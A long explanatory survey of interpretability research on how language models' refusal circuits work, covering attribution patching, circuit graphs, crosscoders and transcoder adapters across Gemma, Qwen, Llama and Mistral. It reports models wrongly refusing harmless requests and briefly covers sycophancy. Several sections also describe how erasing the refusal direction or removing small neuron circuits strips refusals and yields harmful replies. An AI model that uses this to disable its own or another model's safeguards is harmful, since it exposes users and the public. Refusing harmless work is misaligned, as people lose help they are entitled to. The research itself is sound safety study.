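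A simple classifier identifies risky prompts by comparing the features active on each prompt with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The benchmark loss nearly disappeared because the classifier flagged almost none of the benchmark questions as risky. The intervention may be just as disruptive as before when the classifier misclassifies a harmless prompt as risky. Ding and colleagues report that this rarely happened on harmless versions of their own requests, where wrongful refusals stayed close to the original rate.

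The 900 requests were revised until the same Qwen model tended to answer them, so the starting rate of 90.3% is partly by design. The method also outperformed earlier SAE methods on three existing sets of harmful requests. However, strengthening refusal may have different benefits and drawbacks in a chat model, which already has a refusal circuit, than in a base model, which has had little or no safety training.

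### Why models refuse harmless requests

The shared core features appear in both wrongful and justified refusals, so weakening them would probably reduce both. To correct only the wrongful refusals, developers would have to find the earlier feature that made a harmless request look harmful.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* shows how to look for such features. The researchers first measured how strongly Gemma 2 2B's activations pointed along the refusal direction in a middle layer. Calling this value $m$, they computed its gradient with respect to the activations $x$ in an earlier layer and compared it with the writing vector $d_i$ of each SAE feature there:

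$$s_i = \nabla_x m \cdot d_i.$$

A positive score means that adding a little of the feature should push the model towards refusal. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, the score isn't multiplied by the feature's activation, so it can identify a feature that is inactive on the prompt but would affect refusal if it became active.

One of the study's three borderline prompts asked for a strategy to hug a person. The highest-scoring features represented sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those with the most negative scores represented social gestures, farewells and greetings. The model seems to treat a hug as more or less acceptable depending on which of these concepts is active.

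Gemma answered the hugging prompt normally until the researchers added the "sexual content" feature. It then refused, saying that it couldn't generate sexually explicit material. The experiment shows how a misreading could cause a wrongful refusal, but not that this misreading has caused one. The researchers also chose the earlier layer arbitrarily. Applying the method to harmless prompts that Gemma does refuse would be a better test, although they suspect that the gradient is less informative once a refusal is strong.

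A refusal feature might also respond to a whole subject. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) looked for this in Gemma 2 2B, using 100 prompts on each of harmless biology, biology with both helpful and harmful uses, and topics close to biological hazards.

| Prompts | Model answered | Model answered while "refusal" features were active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | 84% | 82% |
| Dual-use biology | 76% | 76% |
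| Close to hazards | 33% | 33% |

DeLeeuw suggests that the features may detect biology rather than danger. The two columns are almost identical, so the features were active in nearly every reply that answered the question. The fall from 82% to 33% reflects how often the model answered, not how the features respond to danger.

The figures make it doubtful that these are refusal features, but they don't establish that the features detect biology. Every prompt was about biology, so the features might be active on any technical text, or on almost any reply. DeLeeuw chose them by statistical differences between groups of prompts, and many of the top features represented general technical or governance vocabulary. Testing them on harmless questions about cooking or car repair would help show whether they are specific to biology.

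The behavioural results give a better reason to suspect that models react to a topic's reputation. Gemma refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in many places but not a biological weapons risk, and none of the original hazard-related prompts. However, those original prompts described categories of request instead of asking direct questions, and Gemma refused 67% of hazard-related prompts once DeLeeuw made them explicit. The psilocybin figures come from only three or four prompts per group.

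## Refusal circuits found without sparse features

Researchers can also look for refusal circuits without training a dictionary. They treat whole attention heads, or whole attention and MLP layers, as the nodes of a graph and measure how much each connection matters. This avoids transcoder errors and lets attention patterns change freely. But the nodes have no labels, so even if we know that an MLP layer matters for refusal, we can't tell whether it responds to weapons, insults or the chat format.

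### Scoring the connections between components

Every component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream. The edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that came from $u$. Activation patching, which Arditi and Obeso used on whole activations in Llama-2, can also test a single edge:

1. Run the model once with the behaviour present (the clean run) and once with it absent (the corrupted run), and save every component's output.
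2. Repeat the corrupted run, but give $v$ the contribution that $u$ made in the clean run.
3. Measure how far this moves the result, such as the refusal margin, towards its clean value.

This requires a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a few runs. For each edge, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of the result with respect to $v$'s input.

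A single gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the result stays at 0 until an edge's contribution reaches 1, then rises by 2 for each further unit. If the contribution is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, restoring it raises the result by 2. The gradient in the corrupted run is 0, so the estimate is 0. The gradient in the clean run is 2, so the estimate is 4. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs:

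$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\text{point } i}.$$

Here $m$ is the result and $T$ is the number of points. In the example, the average gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2, which is correct. In a real model, the scores are still approximate, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that attribution patching can give a component's effect the wrong sign. Researchers therefore use the scores to select a set of edges and then test the whole set in the model.

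### A graph of 699 edges

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the model at a middle layer and looked for the earlier edges that produce the refusal coordinate, the size of the activation's component along the refusal direction. Both runs used the same harmful prompts, but in the corrupted run they erased the refusal direction throughout the network.

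They found a connected graph with 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges, or 0.27%. "Connected" means that every edge lies on a complete path from the start of the network to the refusal coordinate. Two scores measure how well a set of edges $C$ accounts for the difference between the runs:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ clean}) - m(\text{corrupt})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupt})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{only } C \text{ corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupt})}.$$

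$F$ measures sufficiency as the share of the difference that returns when only these edges keep their clean values. $N$ measures necessity as the share that disappears when only these edges take their corrupted values. On 64 new prompts, the graph scored 98.8% on $F$ and 93.9% on $N$. Both scores describe the refusal coordinate inside the model, not how often the model refused.

The researchers tested refusals with a different set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores, which don't have to form complete paths. They let the model write full replies to 64 harmful prompts.

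| Condition | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction erased | 6.3% |
| Refusal direction erased, except that the 3,000 edges keep their clean values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges take their corrupted values | 20.3% |

Just over 1% of the edges were enough to sustain refusal, and the model rarely refused without them. Three random graphs of the same size had almost no effect on the refusal log-odds.

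### Restoring one coordinate

Corrupting the 3,000 edges lowered the average refusal log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73. The researchers then restored only the refusal coordinate at the middle layer, which is one number per prompt token, and left the rest of the activation corrupted. The log-odds rose to 4.10, a recovery of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

This suggests that the edges affect refusal almost entirely through the refusal direction. However, the design makes a high figure more likely, because the corrupted values came from a run in which the researchers had erased that direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say that the result depends on this circuit and on a measure taken at the end of the prompt, and they don't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

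They also studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by comparing natural runs in which the instructions asked for sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. Swapping only the sycophancy coordinate between these runs removed 29.7% of the difference in the model's preference between stored answers, while swapping the whole activation removed 80.8%. Refusal may be simpler than sycophancy, but the 29.7% isn't directly comparable to the 94.2% for refusal. A swap between harmful and harmless requests would be a closer equivalent for refusal, and it might give a lower figure.

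The 699-edge graph ends at the middle layer, so the researchers added 10,000 later edges to extend it to the reply. When only this combined circuit kept its clean values, the model refused 90.6% of prompts, compared with 98.4% normally and 31.3% with the direction erased. With a circuit of the same size found in a single search from input to output, it refused only 51.6%. The single search needed about twice as many edges to produce a connected circuit that matched the combined one on $F$.

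A third circuit, of 8,000 edges after the middle layer, carried nearly all the effect of pushing the model away from refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu stress that such a circuit shows how an intervention spreads, and that the unmodified model may use other edges to refuse. They also studied only one model, and their method returns one high-scoring graph, though several might exist.

### Attention separates the prompts, MLP layers push on both

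Because both runs in the refusal experiment used harmful prompts, the 699-edge graph can't show how the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* makes that comparison in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. For each attention or MLP layer $c$, the researchers computed its average output at the last token before the reply, subtracted the average for harmless prompts from that for harmful ones, and projected the difference $r_c$ onto the refusal direction $r^*$:

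$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}.$$

Attention layers had the largest values of $\alpha_c$ in all four models. The researchers conclude that attention provides most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Their evidence is strongest for claims about individual layers, because many small MLP contributions could still add up to a substantial share.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the refusal direction separately for harmful and harmless prompts. MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal about equally on both. Several attention layers pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts but had similarities near or below zero on harmless ones. The MLP layers therefore seem to add a constant push towards refusal, while attention determines whether the total is high enough for the model to refuse.

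With invented numbers, the contributions to the refusal coordinate might look like this:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Attention accounts for 96% of the difference between the prompts but only 56% of the total refusal signal on the harmful prompt. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts would therefore suggest that the MLP layers hardly matter, while comparing a harmful prompt with and without the refusal direction would show that they supply almost half of the refusal signal.

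The researchers searched for a small set of layers that would reproduce the effect of erasing the refusal direction from every layer. Erasing it from 28% to 48% of the layers reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect. Across the four models, these sets contained 32 MLP layers and only 13 attention layers. A constant push toward refusal may explain why MLP layers were more common, since removing it makes refusal less likely even though it doesn't help the model distinguish prompts.

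Two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B had negative values of $\alpha_c$, and the paper concludes that the layers push against refusal. A negative value alone doesn't establish this, because a layer that contributes 1.5 on harmful prompts and 1.7 on harmless ones also gets a negative value, although it pushes towards refusal on both.

These findings cover only the layers before the one where the researchers read the refusal direction, so they don't conflict with Weng and colleagues' result for late MLP layers.

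### Using a circuit to strengthen refusal

If a circuit controls refusal, changing its weights should change what the model refuses. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used edge attribution with integrated gradients to choose which weights to edit. They considered only the output channels of MLP layers and kept the top 15% or 20%, which is less than 5% of the model's parameters. They then fine-tuned only these weights so that the model would refuse one category of harmful request.

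The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which originally refused 1.2% to 1.4% of harmless prompts. As a control, the researchers made a similar edit that could change all the MLP output weights.

| Category | Harmful refused, original | Harmful refused, circuit edit | Harmful refused, control | Harmless refused, circuit edit | Harmless refused, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 2.6% | 15.4% |
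| Hate | 61.8% | 83.6% | 79.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Health | 12.2% | 51.4% | 49.2% | 10.8% | 13.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 63.8% | 63.6% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

The circuit edit raised refusals in every category. Its advantage over the control was large for crime, where it avoided most of the wrongful refusals, but small or absent elsewhere. After the edit, the six Llama and Gemma models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful requests. Both extremes came from Gemma 3 12B, the lowest for health and the highest for hate. Health and legal requests were harder throughout, presumably because the line between acceptable and unacceptable advice is less clear.

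The edits mostly preserved general abilities. Depending on the category, the edited Llama model scored 62.3% to 64.1% on MMLU, compared with 63.1% originally, and 83.2% to 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 84.4%. The largest loss was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score fell from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content. O'Brien and colleagues found far larger losses when they amplified a refusal feature on every token, although the models and methods differ.

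The edits separate harmful from harmless prompts better than they separate one kind of harm from another. On SORRY-Bench, editing the Llama model for crime also raised its refusal rate from 76% to 95% on hate requests, from 65% to 100% on legal ones and from 50% to 90% on health ones. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to a shared refusal circuit. On average, 57% of the channels selected for either of two categories were selected for both (a Jaccard overlap of 0.57), compared with about 11% for two random selections of the same size.

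The method used to select the channels may also explain the overlap. It compared the same harmful request followed by a refusing opening and by a complying one, using openings from the same lists for every category. The channels therefore distinguish refusing replies from complying ones, and their overlap may reflect shared refusal phrases, whether or not the model detects different harms in the same way.

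Kasliwal and colleagues ran another control that casts doubt on whether the edit has to target a particular circuit. They repeated the training on the *lowest*-scoring channels. In Llama, this lowered refusal rates for harmful requests by about 20 percentage points on average compared with the original edit, as expected if the scores identify important channels. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was only about 4 points, and training the low-scoring channels produced more refusals of harmful health requests (62.6% against 52.2%), though also many more wrongful refusals. Fine-tuning can evidently teach refusal through channels that contributed little to it before, so a successful edit is weaker evidence about the original circuit than a test that leaves the weights unchanged. All these results come from a single training run per setting.

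### Can an MLP transcoder find the deciding step?

If it is mostly attention that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, an MLP transcoder may show only how an MLP layer responds to the result. For example, a "harmful request" feature at the end of the prompt may activate because an attention head has just moved evidence of harm there.

A defender of transcoders can reply that, although transcoders don't replace attention heads, the edges of an attribution graph pass through attention outputs, so the graph still shows which earlier features supplied the evidence.

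*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides some support for this reply. The researchers added or subtracted a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B and studied how the change spread to the model's output. Freezing all attention patterns removed only 8.8% of the intervention's effect on average, while freezing the heads' values, the vectors that determine what a head copies, removed 64%. Refusal signals thus spread mainly through what the heads copy, which an attribution graph with frozen attention can represent.

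Component studies can sometimes identify what a head copies. Cheng and colleagues multiplied the refusal direction by each head's value and output matrices and looked up which words the result promoted. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, the promoted words included "forbidding" and "prohibition".

However, Cheng and colleagues inserted the refusal signal partway through the network, so their experiment shows how later heads pass it on but not how earlier heads detect the harmful words in the prompt. That detection may depend on where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

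*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a head in Qwen3-8B that seems to work this way. It attends mainly to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts, and to ordinary punctuation in matched prompts with the same syntax. Disabling this head, which Frank calls a gate, reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads he tested. He found similar dependence in Phi-4-mini (three of five heads) and Gemma 2 2B (two of three). A transcoder graph could include what the gate copied from the sensitive word, but it would not show why the gate attended there. Such a graph would also normally combine all heads into one edge, so the gate might be hard to identify.

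The gate contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal words in Qwen3-8B, so a method that measures only direct effects would miss it. Attribution graphs include indirect effects, except those that involve a change in attention patterns. Disabling the gate could affect both what later heads copy and where they attend, so Frank's test doesn't show how much of the gate's influence a graph would capture. The "refuse and redirect" feature in Haiku is a clearer example of an influence that a frozen graph leaves out.

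The evidence about the gate also has limits. Because Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of Frank's 120 political prompts, much of that analysis concerns a tendency to refuse rather than actual refusals. Frank tested Phi-4-mini on safety prompts, and human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 replies normally and 32 with the gate disabled. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8. As in Llama-2, no single head seems to determine whether the model refuses.

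In a transcoder graph of one harmful prompt, the features behind the constant push from MLP layers could look influential even if they are equally active on harmless prompts. The chat-format features that support refusal in Haiku may be an example. Comparing the graph's edges with those in a graph of a matched harmless prompt would show which features differ.

Researchers could use the same pairs to test the role of attention by running each harmful prompt with the attention patterns recorded on its harmless counterpart. If the model still refused, the features and what the heads copy would be enough to explain the refusal, and freezing attention would leave out little of the circuit. If the model answered, where the heads attend would be part of the refusal circuit, and a larger or more accurate MLP transcoder would not recover that part.

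## What fine-tuning adds to the refusal circuit

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished chat models, which can't show when their refusal circuits formed. Instruction tuning might build new components for refusing, or it might mostly connect and strengthen those formed in pretraining. Weng and colleagues found that base models already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests reuse. Other findings suggest that tuning builds new components. For example, Anthropic claims that Haiku formed a general "harmful request" feature during fine-tuning, and harm pressure is absent in its base model. To decide between the two, researchers have to compare a base model with its tuned version.

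### Does the refusal direction exist before tuning?

Arditi and colleagues measured how closely activations aligned with the refusal directions of chat models such as Llama-3 8B Instruct, both in each chat model and in its base model. The alignment was similar in both, so they concluded that the direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction computed in a base model generally didn't work well for steering its tuned versions. The researchers concluded that tuning changes the refusal direction.

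The two results are compatible. The tuned model's direction might contain a component from the base model plus others that tuning added. Activations in the base model would then point partly along the tuned direction, but the base direction alone would be too incomplete to control the tuned model. This would also explain why the tuned model's direction transfers to the base model, as earlier work cited in the paper reports. Alternatively, the base direction may fail to control the tuned model because base models refuse too rarely to give a good estimate of it.

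### A refusal circuit in a base model

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for whole circuits instead of directions. They searched the MLP layers for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals without the other neurons, and whose removal would make the model comply. The search trains an on/off switch for each neuron but never changes the model's weights, so any circuit it finds already existed in the model.

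The untuned models refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the search. Every model refused all of these requests when only the selected neurons were switched on, and refused none when only the other neurons were on. The selected neurons hold less than 1% of each model's parameters, although the attention heads stay fully intact in both cases.

The 100% refusal rate was measured on 50 prompts, so the true rate could be about 94%. More importantly, it doesn't show how the circuit treats harmless requests. A damaged model that writes "I cannot" after any prompt would score as well as a circuit that recognises harm. Such damage is a serious possibility because switching off 99% of the MLP neurons removes most of what a model can do, and the search never rewarded a helpful answer to a harmless request. Yu and colleagues measured wrongful refusals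 in the complete models, before and after further training, but not in the isolated circuits.

The removal tests are more informative because they leave the rest of the model in place. The table below shows the results on 159 requests from HarmBench, with a same-sized random set of neurons as a control.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, intact model | 55% | 61% | 36% |
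| Refusals, circuit removed | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusals, random neurons removed | 38% | 23% | 42% |
| Harmful replies, intact model | 48% | 33% | 42% |
| Harmful replies, circuit removed | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Harmful replies, random neurons removed | 49% | 64% | 35% |

Removing the circuit eliminated almost all refusals, and the models still wrote replies coherent enough for a classifier to judge them harmful. In Qwen, however, removing random neurons also cut refusals by more than half, so some of the effect there may be general damage to the model. Yu and colleagues tried only one random set per model. Only the Llama and Qwen results concern base models. The test used an instruction-tuned Mistral because the base version doesn't follow requests reliably.

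These results support the view that pretraining leaves a weak but working refusal mechanism. They don't establish that this mechanism detects harm, since the neurons could be the ones a model needs to write a refusal, whatever triggers it.

### Following the circuit through training

Yu and colleagues then trained the Llama base model to refuse and searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start of training to 78% after 20 checkpoints. The overlap between the base model's circuit and those from a few steps into training was about 60%.

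Independent searches at a *single* checkpoint found circuits that shared only 26% of their combined neurons, or about 4,100 neurons for two circuits of 10,000, and each circuit could produce refusals. A model therefore contains many possible refusal circuits, and a search that starts from the old circuit will tend to settle on one nearby. This means the overlap between the circuits found before and after tuning is not enough to conclude that tuning kept more than half of the original.

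The 60% figure shows that a modified version of the old circuit still works in the tuned model, but not that the tuned model normally uses it. Removing the base model's unmodified circuit from the tuned model would be a more direct test. If the tuned model then stopped refusing, that would show it still depends on the old neurons.

A training experiment gives some further support for reuse. Yu and colleagues taught models to refuse by changing only the neurons in the original circuit, or only the same number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, Llama gave harmful replies on HarmBench 5.5% of the time after circuit training and 20.3% after random-neuron training. The corresponding figures were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. The circuit is evidently a good place to strengthen refusal. But training random neurons also reduced Llama's rate from 50.3% to 20.3%,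 and Kasliwal and colleagues similarly taught refusal through channels that had contributed little to it.

After the narrower training, Llama wrongly refused only 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 18.8% after training without the restriction. But it still gave harmful replies 62.0% of the time to harmful prompts worded like the harmless ones, barely less than the 64.5% before training, while unrestricted training reduced this to 50.5%. Strengthening the old circuit seems to have made Llama refuse obviously harmful prompts without making it much better at recognising subtly harmful ones.

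### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder could in principle show which concepts tuning adds, which *SafeEvo* can't do because neurons have no labels. The crosscoder in the Haiku study of harm pressure spanned several layers of one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead trained one on the middle layer of both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

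The crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes one activation $f_j$ for each feature $j$. Each feature has two writing vectors, one per model. Leaving out biases, the reconstructions are

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a concept matters in both models, both vectors should be long. If only the chat model uses it, the base vector should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore sort features by

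$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a feature with no base vector and 0.5 for one with two equally long vectors. Values of 0.9 or more count as "chat-only".

By this measure, an ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma, but Minder and colleagues show that most of them also exist in the base model. The error comes from the L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two vectors.

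Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and its concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model (the numbers are invented). With a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the loss for a base vector of length $n$ is $(0.4 - n)^2 + n$. This is lowest at $n = 0$, so training shrinks the base vector to zero and leaves the concept in the reconstruction error. The chat vector ends up with length 1.5. The feature then has $\Delta_j = 1$ and looks entirely new, although tuning only made the concept stronger.

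The penalty can also cause training to split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A single feature with a vector of length 1 in each model adds the same penalty as a chat-only and a base-only feature of length 1 combined, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect both faults, they calculated how much of each supposedly new feature was still present in the base model's activations. They then trained a second crosscoder, which drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Fewer of its features were labelled chat-only, but most of these passed the same test, and it had more genuinely chat-specific features than the first crosscoder.

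The chat-specific features include some related to refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to statements based on stereotypes, such as a user's dislike of French people, but not to a question about building a bomb. Other chat-specific features respond to false claims by the user, questions about the model's own emotions and missing information. Tuning therefore seems to add or reshape features for particular reasons to refuse, in addition to any general refusal feature.

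About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template markers, where the studies of Haiku, Llama-2 and Gemma also located much of the refusal signal. To test how features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between these predictions and the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of the reply, the more chat-specific half of the features they tested closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half only 6%. The test used ordinary conversations, so it is evidence that the chat-specific features affect the output as a group, but not that the refusal features do in particular.

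The crosscoder also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that tuning has made active on different inputs. For example, a feature for harmful instructions might have developed from one that responded to crime in ordinary text. "Chat-specific" therefore means that the base model doesn't represent the concept in the same way on the same text, but tuning may not have created the feature.

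### Learning only the change

A crosscoder compares activations but doesn't show how the MLP layers compute them. *Transcoder adapters* do this for the changes that tuning makes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, freeze the base model's MLP layers and train a transcoder $T$ beside each one to supply what is missing:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

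An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the whole layer, even though fine-tuning may have left most of it unchanged. An adapter's features represent only what fine-tuning changed. All other parts, including the attention heads, come from the tuned model.

The experiments were about reasoning, not refusal. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the tuned model was a version that DeepSeek trained on long reasoning transcripts. The table shows how often each substitute's most likely next token differed from the tuned model's.

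| Substitute for the tuned model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Tuned model with the base model's MLP layers | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| The same with adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| The same with its MLP layers fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row is roughly the best result to expect, given that the researchers trained on different transcripts than DeepSeek did. Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features per layer, so the change in the MLP layers is much simpler to describe than the layers themselves. With adapters, the model also wrote coherent replies thousands of tokens long and usually recovered 50–90% of the tuned model's gains on reasoning tests.

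Only about 8% of the adapter features related directly to reasoning. Hu and colleagues traced one reasoning habit, the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider. In the graph, "Wait" came mainly from features that promote such words. These features received input from features active on the chat template and directly from the words of the text. No feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt. The word-promoting features evidently relied on representations that the base model already had.

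They tested this by adding features to the version with the base model's MLP layers, which hardly ever produced "wait". Adding only the template features brought the rate to 0.2 per thousand tokens, and adding only the word-promoting features brought it to 1.5. Adding both brought it to 8.2, higher than the full adapter's 5.5. Tuning had added a short link between the chat format and a few words, while much of the rest still came from the base model.

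Refusal could work similarly, since it also begins with a few fixed words and depends on the template. An adapter between a base model and its chat version could test this. If the adapter's refusal features drew mainly on the base model's representations of harm, fine-tuning would mostly have connected existing representations to refusal. If they depended on other adapter features that detect harm, fine-tuning would also have built new detectors.

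However, an adapter can't explain changes to attention. Hu and colleagues could largely ignore these changes because the tuned attention heads produced little reasoning without the tuned MLP layers. Anyone studying refusal would have to repeat that control, because attention may account for much of the model's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Using a base model's transcoder on a tuned model

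Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse a set trained on the base model. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained most of their dictionaries on the pretrained Gemma 2 models and released SAEs for an instruction-tuned version only at the 9B size. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced code written by the instruction-tuned 2B model, using transcoders they credit to Gemma Scope. Zhang and colleagues also used base-model transcoders on an instruction-tuned model when they studied refusal features at the assistant header.

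He and colleagues trained a classifier to find incorrect lines of code from the shape of the attribution graphs. In Python, it ranked a faulty line above a correct one 79.9% of the time, compared with about 51% for the best alternative, so the mismatched graphs contain useful information. But the classifier partly relies on how much of the influence comes from error nodes, so it can predict well even where the transcoder's features explain little.

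For refusal, the features themselves matter, and the mismatch can hide the ones that tuning added. When researchers apply a base model's transcoder TC to a tuned model, the error node at each layer holds

$$e = \big[\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\big] + \big[\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is everything that tuning changed in the layer, which is what an adapter would learn. The graph represents this change as an error node with no incoming edges. The second bracket is the transcoder's usual inaccuracy, which may grow because the tuned model produces inputs that the base model rarely did.

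An MLP layer might add 1.0 to the refusal margin in the base model and 1.8 after tuning (again with invented numbers). If the transcoder predicts 0.9, the graph will attribute 0.9 to features and 0.9 to the error node, of which 0.8 comes from tuning. The local replacement model will still match the tuned model exactly. A researcher might then conclude that refusal relies on old features plus some noise, even though tuning produced most of that noise. Feature labels can also mislead, since a feature that meant "danger" in the base model's texts may have a new role in the tuned model.

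It is hard to say how often this happens, because most tests concern SAEs and general text. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that base SAEs worked about as well as chat SAEs on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that inserting a base SAE raised next-token prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The difference is small, but the test used web text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also showed that SAEs with similar losses can differ in how well they reconstruct the refusal direction.

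Transfer can also fail at particular depths. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, base SAEs transferred well to the tuned model at five depths but not at the deepest layer tested. If the same holds for ordinary chat models, transfer would fail close to the late MLP layers that promote refusal words.

A researcher who has only a base model's transcoders can run several checks before trusting a refusal graph:

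| Check | Sign that the transcoder misses something |
|---|---|
| Compare the unexplained variance in the base and tuned models, layer by layer, at the template markers | It is much higher in the tuned model |
| Compare refused requests with ordinary chats in the tuned model | Reconstruction is worse on the refusals |
| Divide the influence of error nodes by that of features | The ratio is higher when the model refuses than when it answers |
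| Leave out the error vectors and run the tuned model | The refusal weakens or disappears |
| Give the tuned model the base model's MLP layers | The refusal weakens or disappears |
| Trace the same prompts with transcoders trained on the tuned model | Influential features have no match in the base dictionary |

The second check follows the design of *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether a tool trained on a model does worse on fine-tuned versions of that model when prompts involve the subject of the fine-tuning. The third uses a ratio that He and colleagues calculate for each graph, and the fifth uses the control from the adapter study.

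The fifth check is most useful when the model keeps refusing, because that would mean the changes to the MLP layers weren't needed for the refusal. If refusals disappear, the cause could be either missing refusal features or a poor fit between the original MLP layers and the fine-tuned attention heads.

The last check is the most direct, but it normally requires training a second set of transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 already includes transcoders for both versions of each Gemma 3 model. Zhao and colleagues avoided the mismatch in Llama by training their transcoders on the instruction-tuned model. However, their web texts contained no chats, so the transcoders could still lack features specific to refusal.
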